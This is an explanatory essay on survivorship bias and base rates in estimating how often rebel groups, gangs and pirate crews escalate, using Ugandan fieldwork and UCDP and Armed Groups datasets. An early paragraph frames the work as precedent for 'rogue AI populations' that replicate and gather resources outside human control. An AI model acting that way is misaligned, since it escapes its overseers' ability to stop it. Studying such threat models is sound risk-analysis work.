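# Survivorship Bias and Base Rates in Studying Armed Groups That Escalated

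## What survivorship bias does to the study of armed groups

An armed group is an organised non-state group that uses violence, such as a rebel movement, terrorist organisation, street gang, drug cartel or pirate crew. Most stay small or collapse early. A few have grown into armies, taken cities or overthrown governments, and history books mostly cover those few. Anyone who wants to judge how dangerous a new group might become needs to know what share of all armed groups come to threaten a state.

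A base rate is the share of a defined population that reaches a defined outcome, before an analyst knows anything about the single case. To calculate one for escalation, a researcher divides the number of groups that escalated by the number that formed. The first number is fairly easy to find, since a group that fought a war leaves graves, court cases and newspaper reports. The number that formed is hard to find because a band that soldiers break up in its second month may leave no trace that a scholar abroad could find. Lewis, in *How Insurgency Begins*, describes rebel groups that started as small clandestine bands in remote areas, often before they had a name. Only four of the sixteen that formed in Uganda from 1986 became a viable threat.

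The same question now comes up about rogue AI populations, which are copies of AI systems that run, obtain resources and replicate outside human control. Under the rogue replication threat model, these copies could multiply faster than the authorities shut them down, so insurgents, gangs and pirates are an obvious place to look for precedent.

### Missing failures

Survivorship bias is the error caused by a record that includes the cases that lasted or succeeded and omits the others. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* examines this bias in companies. The firms a manager can observe have outlived many others, and books and the business press favour the successful ones among them. The manager therefore sees too few failures and may pick up false beliefs about what good management is. Armed groups pass through the same two filters. Weak groups die out,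 and reporters and historians then choose which of the rest to write about.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 1,000 armed groups form in a region over a few decades, and 10 of them escalate to a war that kills 1,000 people in a year. The surviving record contains all 10, because wars are hard to miss, but only 40 of the 990 groups that did not escalate that far.

| | Escalated | Did not escalate | Total | Share that escalated |
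|---|---|---|---|---|
| All groups that formed | 10 | 990 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Groups on record | 10 | 40 | 50 | 20% |

A researcher who trusts the record will report that one group in five escalates, when the true rate is one in a hundred. All 50 entries may be accurate, so checking them more carefully would not help.

The trouble comes from uneven coverage, where coverage means the share of groups of a given kind that a dataset manages to record. Here it is 100 percent for the groups that escalated and about 4 percent (40 of 990) for the groups that did not. The arithmetic is simplest in odds:

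apparent odds = true odds × (coverage of escalated groups ÷ coverage of failed groups)

The true odds of escalation are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. Coverage of the escalated groups is 24.75 times as high as coverage of the failures, so the apparent odds are 24.75 to 99, or 1 to 4, which gives the apparent rate of 20 percent. If the record had lost half the groups of each kind, it would hold 5 that escalated and 495 that failed, and the rate would still be the correct 1 percent. Even large gaps in a dataset therefore need not distort the rate, as long as the same share of each kind of group is missing. Searching harder for failures reduces the distortion, but slowly. If researchers tracked down half of the 990, the apparent rate would still be about 2 percent, double the true one.

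The formula can also be used to calculate the true rate from the recorded rate, but only if we know what share of failures the dataset records. That share cannot be calculated from the dataset alone. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish university project, produces some of the most widely used figures on armed conflict. According to the *UCDP Conflict Termination Dataset Codebook* (Kreutz, 2021), the program's dataset on how conflicts end has no code for missing data. Where the coders suspected a conflict but lacked the evidence to include it, the dataset shows no conflict. The program keeps a separate list of unclear cases.

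### Choosing only the successes

Selection on the outcome means choosing cases because they had the result the researcher wants to explain. It is a mistake in research design that a researcher can make even with a perfect archive.

Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, gives an example from the study of economic development. Scholars had looked at a handful of fast-growing economies (usually Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico), noticed that all their governments controlled organised labour, and concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes argued that by studying only successes, they had collected half the information they needed. When Geddes scored a much wider set of developing countries on labour repression, including slow growers, the relationship disappeared. Repression accounted for 7 percent of the variation in growth, and the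 slope was slightly negative.

Choosing cases by region was no more reliable. East Asian economies grew unusually fast on average, so choosing that region effectively meant selecting for high growth. Within the region, repression seemed to account for 56 percent of the variation in growth. Studying insurgency by reading about countries with famous wars selects cases by outcome in much the same way.

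The invented groups can show how this differs from survivorship bias. Suppose 9 of the 10 escalated groups had a rural base. A researcher who reads only those ten histories will conclude that a rural base helps groups escalate. But if 891 of the 990 failures also had a rural base, then 9 of 900 rural groups escalated and 1 of 100 urban groups did. Both rates are 1 percent, so a rural base does not explain escalation. The researcher's mistake was leaving out the failures, and including them corrects it.

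Comparing successes with failures, as Geddes recommends, corrects survivorship bias only if the recorded failures are typical. Newspapers have their offices in cities, so they may miss more of the rural failures. Suppose the 40 recorded failures split evenly, 20 rural and 20 urban. Of the rural groups on record, 9 of 29 escalated (31 percent), compared with 1 of 21 urban groups (5 percent). A rural base again looks like a powerful cause, this time because the record leaves out too many rural failures.

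### The escalation ladder

Escalation is a group's move to a higher rung of a ladder, and a claim that a group escalated means little unless we know which rung it reached. The six rungs used here combine Janet Lewis's test of viability with UCDP's two death thresholds and two measures of control.

| Rung | Test |
|---|---|
| Formed | People have organised themselves in order to use violence |
| Viable | The group has held a base in the target country for about three months with at least about 100 fighters |
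| 25 battle deaths in a year | Fighting between the group and a government has killed at least 25 people in one calendar year |
| 1,000 battle deaths in a year | The same fighting has killed at least 1,000 people in one calendar year |
| Holds territory | The group, and not the government, controls a place and the people in it |
| Defeats the government | The group has ousted the government or forced it to give up |

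Groups at the earliest stage are the hardest to detect. The US Government's *Guide to the Analysis of Insurgency* (2012) divides an insurgency's life into four stages: preinsurgency, incipient conflict, open insurgency and resolution. In the preinsurgency stage, the organisers recruit, train and stockpile arms mostly underground, and their public activity can look like ordinary politics. Often the first attacks alert analysts, and even then the government frequently attributes them to bandits or criminals. A nascent group, one that cannot yet sustain large-scale violence, may form and collapse entirely within this early period.

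*Initiating Insurgency*, a research poster on the Ugandan rebels, provides the test for a viable group and describes it as a minimal threshold for challenging a central government's authority. The test measures staying power, so a group could pass it without killing anybody.

Most quantitative research includes an armed group only once its fighting has caused 25 battle deaths. The *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson 2026) also requires that the group has announced a name and is fighting over a stated aim concerning government or territory. The deaths must occur within one calendar year and in fighting between one group and one government. If two groups pursue the same aim and each has clashes that kill 20 people, the dataset records no conflict, despite the total of 40 deaths. Thirty deaths between June and September meet the threshold, but thirty between November and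 February may not, because they can be split across two calendar years. A single event can be enough, as the 1998 Omagh bombing was in Northern Ireland. Deaths count regardless of who did the killing, so a group can also reach the threshold by losing 25 of its own members in one raid.

UCDP classifies a conflict as a war in any year with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A second variable in Pettersson's codebook marks conflicts that have passed 1,000 battle deaths in total since they began. A long, low-intensity insurgency can pass that total without ever having a year of war.

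The top two rungs concern control, and groups do not always reach them in order. According to the US Government guide, some insurgencies skip stages and others return to earlier ones. The guide also says that politically organised insurgents emphasise shadow governments over military power as the way to hold territory. Such a group could run a district before the fighting around it had killed many people. In Romania in December 1989, the National Salvation Front, which UCDP codes as the rebel side, ousted the Ceaușescu regime within days of forming. Other groups come very close to the top but get no further. *Capitals Under Siege* (Uzonyi, 2025) notes that many rebels have reached the capital and still lost the war.

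Even victory is a loose category. Kreutz codes a rebel victory when the rebels oust the government or comprehensively defeat their opponent. The other categories are peace agreements, ceasefires, government victories, low activity, and cases where one of the parties ceases to exist. *Rethinking rebel victory in civil war* (Wedgwood Young and Florea, 2025) argues that the usual labels for how civil wars end obscure large differences among the cases they cover.

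### Groups that do not want to govern

"State-threatening" has no single meaning, partly because armed groups want different things. The US Government guide lists five broad goals for insurgents. Revolutionaries want to replace the political order, reformists want to change policy, separatists want independence for a region, and resistance movements want an occupier to leave. Insurgents the guide calls commercialist want wealth and seek political power only as a means to it. A separatist movement that wins its region has fully achieved its goal, even though the government it fought may still be in power.

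Gangs and pirate crews resemble the commercialist type, and most do not want to take over a government. If an analyst puts 5,000 street gangs in the denominator and counts how many defeated a government, the rate will be close to zero, mostly because gangs rarely want to do so. The rate would therefore be a poor guide to how much damage they can do. For these groups, the highest useful rung is usually holding territory. A gang has reached it when its members decide who may trade in or move through a district and the police cannot enter without a fight. For a pirate crew, the equivalent might be a harbour where no official can arrest them, or a strait where merchant ships must pay them to pass.

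The death thresholds still apply to criminal groups in principle, but an analyst will often have to look for the deaths outside the main dataset. Uppsala University's UCDP does not count a gang with no stated aim over government or territory as a party to a state-based conflict, however many police officers it kills. It puts fighting between Mexican drug cartels in a separate category, non-state conflict. In a 2026 press release, UCDP put deaths in that category at around 14,500 worldwide for 2025, all of which a researcher using only the state-based figures would miss.

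### Which groups, which rung, how long

Every estimate of how often armed groups escalate depends on which groups researchers count, which level of escalation they treat as the outcome, and how long they follow each group. People who quote such rates often leave at least one of these choices unstated.

Thaler writes in *When Rebels Win* that rebels have won nearly a quarter of civil wars since 1945. Four of sixteen groups in Uganda were viable, which is also a quarter, but the similarity is a coincidence. Thaler's figure is the share of civil wars that rebels won, while the Ugandan figure is the share of newly formed groups that managed to hold a base. Neither can replace the other, and multiplying them would not give the chance that a new group will take power, because neither covers the stages in between.

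The newest conflict figures can mislead in a similar way. Uppsala University counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, and 13 of them, or one in five, were wars. That share doesn't measure an armed group's chance of ending up in a war, because all 65 conflicts had already passed 25 deaths and eight were between states, which need not involve a rebel group. The figures also count conflicts rather than groups. Under Pettersson's rules, three rebel groups that fight one government over the same issue make up a single conflict. If one of the three wins, the success rate is 100 percent by conflict and 33 percent by group.

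Mergers cause the same problem. When several Salvadoran rebel groups formed an alliance in 1981, the original groups ceased to exist under Kreutz's rules. An analyst who treats every disappearance as a failure would count this merger as several failures.

Whether a group counts as having escalated can depend on how long a study follows it. In Eritrea, then part of Ethiopia, the first battle deaths came in September 1961, but the fighting did not kill 25 people in a year until three years later. A study that followed each group for only two years would have counted the Eritrean rebels among those that did not escalate. It also matters whether a rate is per year or per lifetime, because a group with a steady 1 percent chance of escalating each year has a chance of nearly 10 percent over a decade.

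Ending observation too early can also mislead researchers about how a group ended. Kreutz looks only at the last year of active conflict and the first inactive year, so he codes the Armed Islamic Group in Algeria as ending through low activity in 2003. Its members still carried out occasional attacks in 2004 and 2005. By 2010 those who remained had joined al-Qaeda in the Islamic Maghreb, which was still fighting.

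## Finding the groups that failed before anyone recorded them

Following groups for longer helps only with those researchers already know about. Counting the rest requires searching for them, as Janet Lewis did in Uganda. Her study gives one of the few direct measures of how many groups the usual sources miss.

### Why early failures leave so little trace

New rebel groups hide because they have few fighters and guns, and even a weak army can destroy them once it learns who their leaders are and where they camp. Lewis argues that they need silence from nearby villagers more than food or recruits. Larson and Lewis (2014), in *Ethnic Grievances or Ethnic Networks?*, quote a local newspaper's report that peasants in Teso, a region of eastern Uganda, answered "mam ajeni" ("I don't know") when soldiers asked about the rebels. Newspapers will usually miss a group that hides this well from the army.

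Groups missing from the record can be fairly large. Fight Obote Back Again (FOBA) formed in eastern Uganda in 1987, set out to overthrow the government and killed several local officials. Accounts of its size vary widely, but it probably had 300 to 500 fighters at its height. Villagers repeatedly informed on it and the army kept driving it out, and it never held a base in Uganda for more than a few weeks. Its only lasting camp was about five kilometres inside Kenya. Larson and Lewis found no trace of it in the standard datasets or in existing histories of Uganda.

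The datasets' entry rules also exclude groups like this. New groups often lack both the announced name and the 25 battle deaths that Pettersson's codebook requires. UCDP accepts groups without an announced name in its separate data on fighting between non-state groups, so an unnamed group can be recorded for fighting other non-state groups but not for fighting the state.

UCDP's list of unclear cases does not fill the gap. According to UCDP's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the list holds conflicts that probably meet all the criteria but lack information on one of them. If coders know that a group killed ten people and then fell apart, they leave it off this list too. UCDP states that it aims to make its data on individual violent events consistent across time and place rather than as complete as possible. That is sensible for comparing wars, but it makes the data a poor record of failed rebellions.

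Datasets can omit the early years even of groups that survive. Correlates of War, a dataset of wars, dates the start of the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA) conflict to 1993, but Lewis dates the group's formation to 1988. A researcher who used the later date to measure how quickly rebels escalate would miss the LRA's first five years.

These gaps affect most research on why civil conflicts start. Lewis reviewed ten political science journals from 2003 to 2019 and found 189 articles with statistical analyses of the onset, incidence or recurrence of civil conflict. Of these, 147 (78 percent) took their measure of conflict from Correlates of War, the UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset, Fearon and Laitin's list, or Sambanis's list. The 147 articles share many of the same missing cases, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it would be if their data were independent.

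### Sixteen groups in Uganda

Uganda is an unusually good place to look for failed rebels because its blanket amnesty for those who renounce violence lets former fighters describe what they did without fear of prosecution. Lewis used documents from the country's Amnesty Commission and did about 14 months of fieldwork across the country between 2009 and 2011. As she records in *Initiating Insurgency*, she conducted over 230 interviews with former rebel leaders, army and intelligence officers, local officials, conflict experts and people who had lived where the groups formed. She also collected every Ugandan newspaper article on armed conflict from 1986 to 2002.

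Larson and Lewis explain that a group counted, regardless of deaths, once it had a command structure and had committed, or explicitly planned, at least one act of violence against the state. A group could therefore enter the list even if soldiers broke it up before its first attack. All the groups on the list said they wanted to take over the central government, so the denominator excludes groups with other aims, such as gangs or separatists.

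Four of the sixteen groups became viable: the LRA, the Holy Spirit Movement, the Uganda People's Army (UPA) and the Allied Democratic Forces (ADF). The other twelve failed to hold a base in Uganda for more than one or two months. Lewis's poster reverses the counts, listing 12 groups as viable and 4 as failed. The book is the better source because it names the viable groups, and Merriman (2020), in *Kinship and insurgency*, reports the same figures from a talk Lewis gave that year.

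The UCDP/PRIO dataset contains seven of the sixteen, and Correlates of War contains only the LRA. The share of groups that became viable depends heavily on which list a researcher uses:

| List | Viable | Failed | Total | Share viable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis's fieldwork | 4 | 12 | 16 | 25% |
| UCDP/PRIO | 4 | 3 | 7 | 57% |
| Correlates of War | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

The middle row is correct only if UCDP's seven groups include all four viable ones, and they appear to. UCDP's *Uganda*, a narrative history of the conflict, describes all four fighting the government after 1986. UCDP shows no recorded fatalities for the Holy Spirit Movement, but its death counts begin in 1989, and the movement had dispersed by the end of 1987, after growing to at least 6,000 troops. *Exclusionary Elite Bargains and Civil War Onset* uses a different definition in its list of Uganda's civil wars, which also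 includes the four groups but not FOBA.

The other three groups in UCDP's seven are probably the Uganda People's Democratic Army (UPDA), the West Nile Bank Front and the Uganda National Rescue Front II, judging by the narrative history. According to UCDP, the UPDA's brigades set up bases in two northern districts in 1986 and pushed the army out of almost all the small towns there. That sounds like a viable group, but Lewis does not include it among her four. If it is one of her twelve failures and should count as viable, the viable share rises from 25 to 31 percent, because there are only sixteen groups in total.

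Groups can also reach the lower stages of escalation out of order. Seven of the sixteen met UCDP's threshold of 25 battle deaths in a year, but only four met the test of viability. At least three groups therefore took part in fighting that killed 25 people in a year without ever holding a base in Uganda for long.

### Correcting the rate

The formula for apparent odds can be turned round to estimate the true odds from an incomplete record:

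true odds = observed odds × (coverage of failed groups ÷ coverage of escalated groups)

For Uganda, "escalated" here means that a group became viable. The UCDP/PRIO dataset includes all 4 viable groups but only 3 of the 12 that failed, so the observed odds of escalation are 4 to 3. Multiplying these odds by 0.25, the share of failures the dataset covers, gives corrected odds of 1 to 3, or an escalation rate of 25 percent.

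That answer was bound to be correct because the coverage figures came from the full list of sixteen. The formula becomes useful when a researcher applies Uganda's coverage to a country where nobody has done the fieldwork. Suppose UCDP/PRIO lists ten groups in such a country and six of them became viable. The observed rate is 60 percent, and the observed odds are 1.5. If, as in Uganda, the dataset includes all the viable groups but only a quarter of the failures, the true odds are 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, and the true rate is about 27 percent.

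The borrowed figure is uncertain, though, because it rests on only twelve failures. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for 3 out of 12 runs from about 5 to 57 percent. Across that range, the corrected rate for the invented country could be anywhere from 8 to 46 percent. Applying this range there also assumes that rebels and reporters behave much as they did in Uganda. Larson and Lewis note that Uganda's groups had no high-value natural resources to loot and little or no foreign help in their first two years. Groups with diamonds or foreign support might survive more often, and might also attract more press attention when they failed.

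The formula cannot correct a dataset that contains no failures. Correlates of War includes one viable Ugandan group and none of the twelve that failed. Its observed odds are therefore infinite and its coverage of failures is zero, so multiplying them does not produce a rate.

Lewis later looked for missing groups across a much wider area. She found 83 armed groups in central and eastern Africa between 1997 and 2015. Gjerløw, who reviewed her book at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, reports that only 32 percent of them (about 27) appear in the UCDP/PRIO dataset. In Uganda, the dataset had included 44 percent.

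The 32 percent figure covers all the groups, but the correction requires separate figures for those that escalated and those that failed. If 20 of the 83 had become viable and the dataset contained all 20, it would have included only about 7 of the 63 failures, or 11 percent. If 10 had become viable and it contained all 10, it would have included about 17 of the 73 failures, or 23 percent. If the dataset is at least as likely to include escalated groups as failed ones, it covers at most 32 percent of the failures in the region.

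The real figure is probably lower still, because Lewis had to rely mostly on news media for the regional data. *Political Entrepreneurs or Bandits?* (2025), a study of how rebellions begin, warns that such data probably undercount groups that committed limited violence and then ended. The same warning applies to the dataset Lewis published in 2023, which extends the search to every country in continental Africa except Somalia. More than 80 percent of the rebel groups in that dataset formed in rural areas, and only about 11 percent formed within a year of a nearby protest, so a researcher who looked for new groups by following public unrest would miss most of them.

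### Rebels who looked like bandits

Some groups are missing because officials and journalists at the time blamed their violence on criminals, so a researcher searching for rebels would pass over the reports. The Islamist insurgency in northern Mozambique began with months of small, unclaimed attacks that the government at first dismissed as crime. Before El Salvador's civil war, observers could not tell whether guerrillas, common criminals or off-duty soldiers were behind the killings.

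*Political Entrepreneurs or Bandits?* explains why this mistake is so common in remote areas of weak states. A new armed group needs weapons and needs to know how quickly the government will react. A night raid on a small police post can provide both. If nobody claims the raid, a government short of money will often blame the usual bandits and spend little on investigating. A gang that only wants to rob people has the same reasons to keep its attacks small and anonymous, so outsiders have trouble telling the two apart at this stage.

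The Chinese Communists are a striking example, given how disciplined their army later became. When Mao Zedong's forces reached the border of Hunan and Jiangxi provinces in October 1927, they raided militias for guns, kidnapped landlords, recruited bandits and camped at traditional bandit sites. Local officials dismissed their leaders as "bandit chiefs".

The Cuban army misjudged Fidel Castro's movement even though it had publicly announced itself. Castro landed with about 80 fighters in December 1956 and soon had fewer than 20. They raided nearby estates, burned sugar fields and attacked one remote army outpost for its weapons, but kept quiet about it. The army took more than a month to acknowledge the attack. One commander told journalists that "only a band of outlaws (not Castro)" remained in the mountains, and the government withdrew the special troops it had sent to hunt the rebels.

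A French official in southern Vietnam in 1945 could not have predicted from the size or behaviour of the Việt Minh and the Bình Xuyên which group would escalate. The Việt Minh had about two hundred members in the south by then, and many of their leaders hid among criminal groups such as the Bình Xuyên, a loose coalition of river pirates with two to three hundred fighters. Both groups raided isolated French positions for arms and supplies. The Việt Minh went on to build an army and fight a full-scale war against France, while the Bình Xuyên made a deal with the French in 1948 and settled down to run rackets in Saigon.

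All three of these detailed histories concern rebellions that grew into major wars, so they are selected on the outcome. They show that famous rebels once passed for bandits, but they cannot show how often a group that passes for bandits becomes a rebel army. The study leaves why only some groups escalate to future work, though it suggests that established criminal organisations rarely become rebel armies, partly because their members resist becoming soldiers.

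Leaving every group that contemporaries called criminal out of the denominator excludes rebels who failed before anyone learned what they wanted, but including them all adds gangs that never meant to challenge the state. Imagine that Uganda had also had 24 small armed bands whose aims nobody ever established. Counting them would lower the share of groups that became viable from 25 percent (4 of 16) to 10 percent (4 of 40). Better archives might not settle which groups to count, since *Political Entrepreneurs or Bandits?* suggests that the leaders of new groups often have both private and political goals and are open to several outcomes. Reporting both rates is therefore more honest than choosing one.

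Two figures in the study indicate that many groups begin with violence small enough to confuse observers. Iris Malone's Armed Groups Dataset lists groups worldwide that formed between 1970 and 2012. About 42 percent of those that went on to fight a large-scale civil war started with low-intensity violence, with fewer than 25 battle deaths for at least the first year. In Lewis's 2023 data on Africa, fewer than a quarter of all rebel groups committed an attack that caused 25 recorded battle deaths in their first year.

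Malone's figure is a share of the groups that escalated to a large war, while Lewis's is a share of all the rebel groups she could find. Both are rough and probably understate how common small beginnings are. Even so, a quiet first year is not enough reason to dismiss a group, since roughly two in five of the groups that later fought large wars had one.

### Where to look for the missing groups

Amnesty records are valuable because former members identify themselves, and because the records include groups that never killed enough people to make the news. But no one will apply if soldiers killed a group's few members, or if the members went home and never mentioned the group again. Benefits can also inflate the records by giving people a reason to invent or exaggerate a rebel past. Under its 2002 peace agreement with the Ugandan government, the Uganda National Rescue Front II obtained army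 places for around 700 rebels, resettlement packages for the rest and ten government positions. Few countries have an amnesty as broad as Uganda's, so in most places these records will be sparse or will not exist.

Interviews are the best way to learn about a group that had no name or left no documents, but memory is unreliable, especially when people know the outcome. Larson and Lewis report that in 2010, 18 of 34 civilians from villages next to the UPA's first bases agreed that most people they knew had at first expected the rebels to capture the capital. Hindsight should have made them less likely to agree, so the real share may have been higher.

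People can also misremember what caused a rebellion. Many people in Teso explain the UPA rebellion by the government's failure to stop devastating cattle raids, and UCDP's narrative history lists the raids as part of the trigger. But Larson and Lewis found that the worst raids came several months after the rebellion had begun. A researcher can reduce such errors by asking rebels, soldiers and villagers about the same events and checking their dates against documents. This takes time, and it works less well for a group with only two or three living witnesses. Such checks matter most when a study goes beyond counting groups to explain why some survived, as Lewis does in linking survival to the ethnic make-up of the area where a group formed.

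A local newspaper report from the time of an unexplained raid may be the only dated trace of a failed group. But reporters often knew less than villagers did. Of the 34 people interviewed near the UPA's first base, 28 had first heard of the rebels from someone else in their village, not from the news media. Newspapers can also get basic facts wrong, as the *Havana Post* did when it badly misreported the casualties of Castro's raid on the outpost. Political pressure makes coverage less reliable too. Africa Portal's *Uganda Conflict Insights* (2023) describes how the authorities harassed independent media as well as the opposition. Searching the press for "bandits", "thugs" and "robbers" as well as "rebels" should recover some of the groups that reporters mislabelled, but it will also produce many false leads.

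Court files may contain details that newspapers lack, such as names, dates, seized weapons and statements about who gave the orders. However, they cover only people whom the police caught alive and prosecutors chose to charge. A prosecutor may also try a real rebel for armed robbery because that is easier to prove, which hides the group among ordinary criminals. Governments also bring false cases. Africa Portal describes politically motivated criminal charges against the Ugandan opposition, and a researcher who believed such charges could add rebel groups that never existed. Counting these invented groups as failures would enlarge the denominator and lower the escalation rate, whereas missing groups raise it.

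All of these sources improve with time. Former rebels speak more freely once a war is over, archives open, and historians compare accounts. *Political Entrepreneurs or Bandits?* concludes that working out which new group committed which act is probably impossible during a conflict. Counts of recent failures will therefore tend to be less complete than counts of older ones. This may make new groups appear to escalate more often than they used to, only because researchers haven't yet found the latest failures.

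## Measuring how often rebel groups reach civil war and how often they win

Lewis spent more than a year counting one country's rebel groups in the field. Nobody could do that for the whole world, so a global rate has to come from published records. Iris Malone's Armed Groups Dataset is the most useful source for measuring how often groups reach 25 and 1,000 battle deaths in a year, because it includes groups that never reached either threshold. To measure how often rebels defeat the government, researchers mostly rely on UCDP's data on how conflicts end. Those data cover wars that stopped, so a victory rate calculated from them has a very different denominator from Malone's rates.

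### What the Armed Groups Dataset counts

*Foreign Sponsorship of Armed Groups and Civil War* (Rubin and Malone, 2024) describes the gap that Malone set out to fill. Earlier datasets on rebel groups, such as the Non-State Actor Dataset and the Dangerous Companions Project, included only groups that had already reached a certain level of violence. Researchers could use them to study why some civil wars grew larger than others, but not to calculate how often groups escalate.

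Malone added groups below the threshold. These are mostly small conspiracies that attack civilians, infrastructure or individual officials, and fight soldiers only when they see an easy chance. Most never get beyond this stage. For each group, the dataset records how it began (such as by splintering from another group or through a merger), whom it first recruited, whether it had a political wing and whether a foreign state backed it. M23, a rebel group in eastern Congo, counts as having combat experience because army mutineers founded it in 2012.

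Each row of the dataset pairs one armed group with one state it targets, so a group that targets two states has two rows. The full dataset covers 1970 to 2012 and has 1,343 groups in 1,432 pairs. To study escalation, Rubin and Malone used 1,198 groups in 1,274 pairs. They left out groups that attacked the target state only outside its own territory, for example at its embassies, because they lacked information on some key variables for those groups.

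In the smaller sample, the published escalation rate of 20.4 percent per pair is close to the rate per group, which lies between 15.4 and 21.7 percent. The sample has 1,198 groups and 76 more pairs than groups, and 260 pairs passed 25 battle deaths in a year. If each of those 260 pairs involved a different group, 21.7 percent of groups escalated that far. If all 76 extra pairs involved groups that passed the threshold against several governments, only 184 groups escalated, or 15.4 percent.

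Rubin and Malone's main analysis also includes groups that few people would think of as potential rebels, such as the Earth Liberation Front and others with purely environmental or anarchist aims. Dropping these groups did not change their findings on foreign sponsorship, but the headline rates include them, which lowers the escalation rate much as including street gangs would.

### From 25 deaths to 1,000

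Of the 1,274 pairs, 260 (20.4 percent) passed 25 battle deaths in a year, and 78 (6.1 percent) passed 1,000. The other 1,014 pairs never reached the lower threshold.

Rubin and Malone count the 260 as civil wars if the group has a name and is running a planned political campaign against the state. Many scholars call fighting on this scale a minor conflict and keep "civil war" for the 78, and some draw the line at 100 deaths. A journalist who wrote that one armed group in five starts a civil war would be using Rubin and Malone's definition correctly. But a civil war by that definition can kill fewer people in a year than one plane crash, so most readers would get the wrong idea.

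Malone's list will also be missing some failures, since a researcher has to know a good deal about a group to fill in its row. Suppose the dataset includes every pair that passed 25 deaths but only half of those that did not. There were then 2,028 failures among 2,288 pairs. The share that passed 25 deaths falls to 11.4 percent, and the share that passed 1,000 falls to 3.4 percent. If the dataset includes only a quarter of the failures, as UCDP/PRIO did in Uganda, the rates are 6.0 and 1.8 percent. Without fieldwork like Lewis's in many more countries, it is hard to know which of these estimates is closest.

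Among the pairs that passed 25 deaths, 78 of 260, or 30 percent, also passed 1,000. This share is more reliable than the one for newly formed groups, because the unrecorded failures never reached 25 deaths and so are not in its denominator. An analyst looking at a group already in a small war can therefore start from about 30 percent with some confidence. For a group that has just formed, the starting figure could be 6 percent or less than 2 percent, depending on how many failures went unrecorded.

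The dataset cannot show how quickly a group moves from one stage to the next, because it has one row per pair and no dates for changes. The speed of escalation varies widely. According to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2025* (2025), the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region did not count as a conflict before 2020 and then became the deadliest since the Rwandan genocide, while fighting in Pakistan and the Philippines went on for two decades with few sudden surges. Researchers also cannot convert Malone's figures into a yearly risk, because the figures count all groups equally even though a group that formed in 1975 had almost four decades to escalate and one that formed in 2011 had about a year.

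The 1,000-death rate may also be too high for groups forming today. Battle deaths averaged almost 210,000 a year between 1946 and 1999 but under 69,000 between 2000 and 2023, even though the number of conflicts rose. More than half of the years Malone covers were in the deadlier period. However, wars between states account for part of the fall in deaths, so it is only weak evidence about rebel groups.

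Lewis's searches in Africa give higher rates than Malone's global list, even though she looked harder for failures. Judged by presence in the UCDP/PRIO dataset, 44 percent of her Ugandan groups passed 25 deaths in a year, as did about 32 percent of those in central and eastern Africa. Her groups were rebels fighting weak states, while Malone's include small militant cells in rich countries with strong police forces. For a new rebel group in central Africa, a third is a better first guess than Malone's 20 percent. Halving Malone's figure to account for missing failures would move the estimate further from the best regional evidence.

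### How UCDP decides that a war has ended

Rubin and Malone give no rate for holding territory, and UCDP's data on how conflicts end do not cover it either. The next available figures are for the final stage of escalation.

UCDP divides each conflict into episodes. An episode is a run of consecutive years with at least 25 battle deaths each, and it ends when a year falls below that number. If the same parties later resume fighting and reach 25 deaths in a year, Kreutz counts a new episode. A long war interrupted by quiet years can therefore be counted as ending three or four times.

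Many episodes end in what Kreutz calls low activity, which means only that deaths fell below 25. The army may have nearly destroyed the rebels, or the rebels may have switched to nonviolent methods, begun to explore talks, stopped to reorganise or started fighting one another. The code does not separate these cases. It probably includes some government victories, since an army that has driven a few survivors into the hills may never receive a surrender.

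Kreutz publishes one version of the data for conflicts and another for pairs of opponents, and the same events can look different in each. For Romania in December 1989, the pair data contain two victories. The National Salvation Front beat the Ceaușescu government on 23 December, and two days later, as the new government, it beat the forces still loyal to Ceaușescu. The conflict data contain only the rebel victory. Kreutz likewise codes a whole conflict as a victory or an agreement when one rebel group wins or signs a peace agreement and the other groups fade away in the same year.

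A rebel victory can also be missing from the conflict data. If another armed group tries to overthrow the new rulers and the fighting kills at least 25 people the following year, the conflict counts as ongoing and has no recorded outcome. A researcher counting victories should therefore use the data on pairs of opponents. Wars between states must be removed first, because the column for the rebel side lists the second country in those wars.

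### How often rebels win

The German research institute IDOS (2015) counted 357 civil war endings in 99 countries between 1946 and 2012. Of these, 124 (35 percent) were military victories for one side, 42 (12 percent) were peace agreements, and 45 (13 percent) were ceasefires. The other 146 (41 percent) had no clear outcome.

The 124 victories include government victories. Wedgwood Young and Florea put rebel victories at about 10 percent of civil war outcomes since 1945, and get a similar figure from UCDP's data. Ten percent of the 357 endings would be about 36 rebel victories, which leaves roughly 88 for governments, or a quarter of all endings. On these figures, governments won more than twice as often as rebels.

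Other counts are much higher. Wedgwood Young and Florea report 21 percent from Correlates of War and up to a third from the political scientist Philip Martin, and Thaler's figure of nearly a quarter falls in between. The counts differ partly because scholars disagree about what a rebel victory is. The rules for including a conflict probably matter too. Correlates of War requires 1,000 battle deaths, so it leaves out many small conflicts that faded away without a winner.

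How conflicts end has also changed a great deal. The figures below come from the Institute for Economics & Peace and from *The Rise of Endless Wars*, an article on the institute's Vision of Humanity website. The last row is the remainder after subtracting the other three.

| How conflicts ended | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Clear victory for either side | 49% | 9% |
| Peace agreement | 23% | 4% |
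| Low activity | about 20% | nearly 70% |
| Ceasefire, or one party ceased to exist | about 8% | about 17% |

The 9 percent includes both government and rebel victories, so rebels won at most about one in eleven of the conflicts that ended in the 2010s, and probably fewer.

Comparing these two decades leaves out the changes between them. Vision of Humanity describes a rise in peace agreements during the 1990s, when the United States was the only superpower and negotiation became more common. During the Cold War, American or Soviet support had often helped one side win outright. Howard and Stark, in *How Civil Wars End*, attribute the change to ideas about how wars should end, arguing that the liberal order after the Cold War made outright military victory less acceptable and negotiated settlement the norm. After 11 September 2001, governments gave more weight to stability and to not negotiating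 with terrorists, and civil wars began to end less often, and less often through talks.

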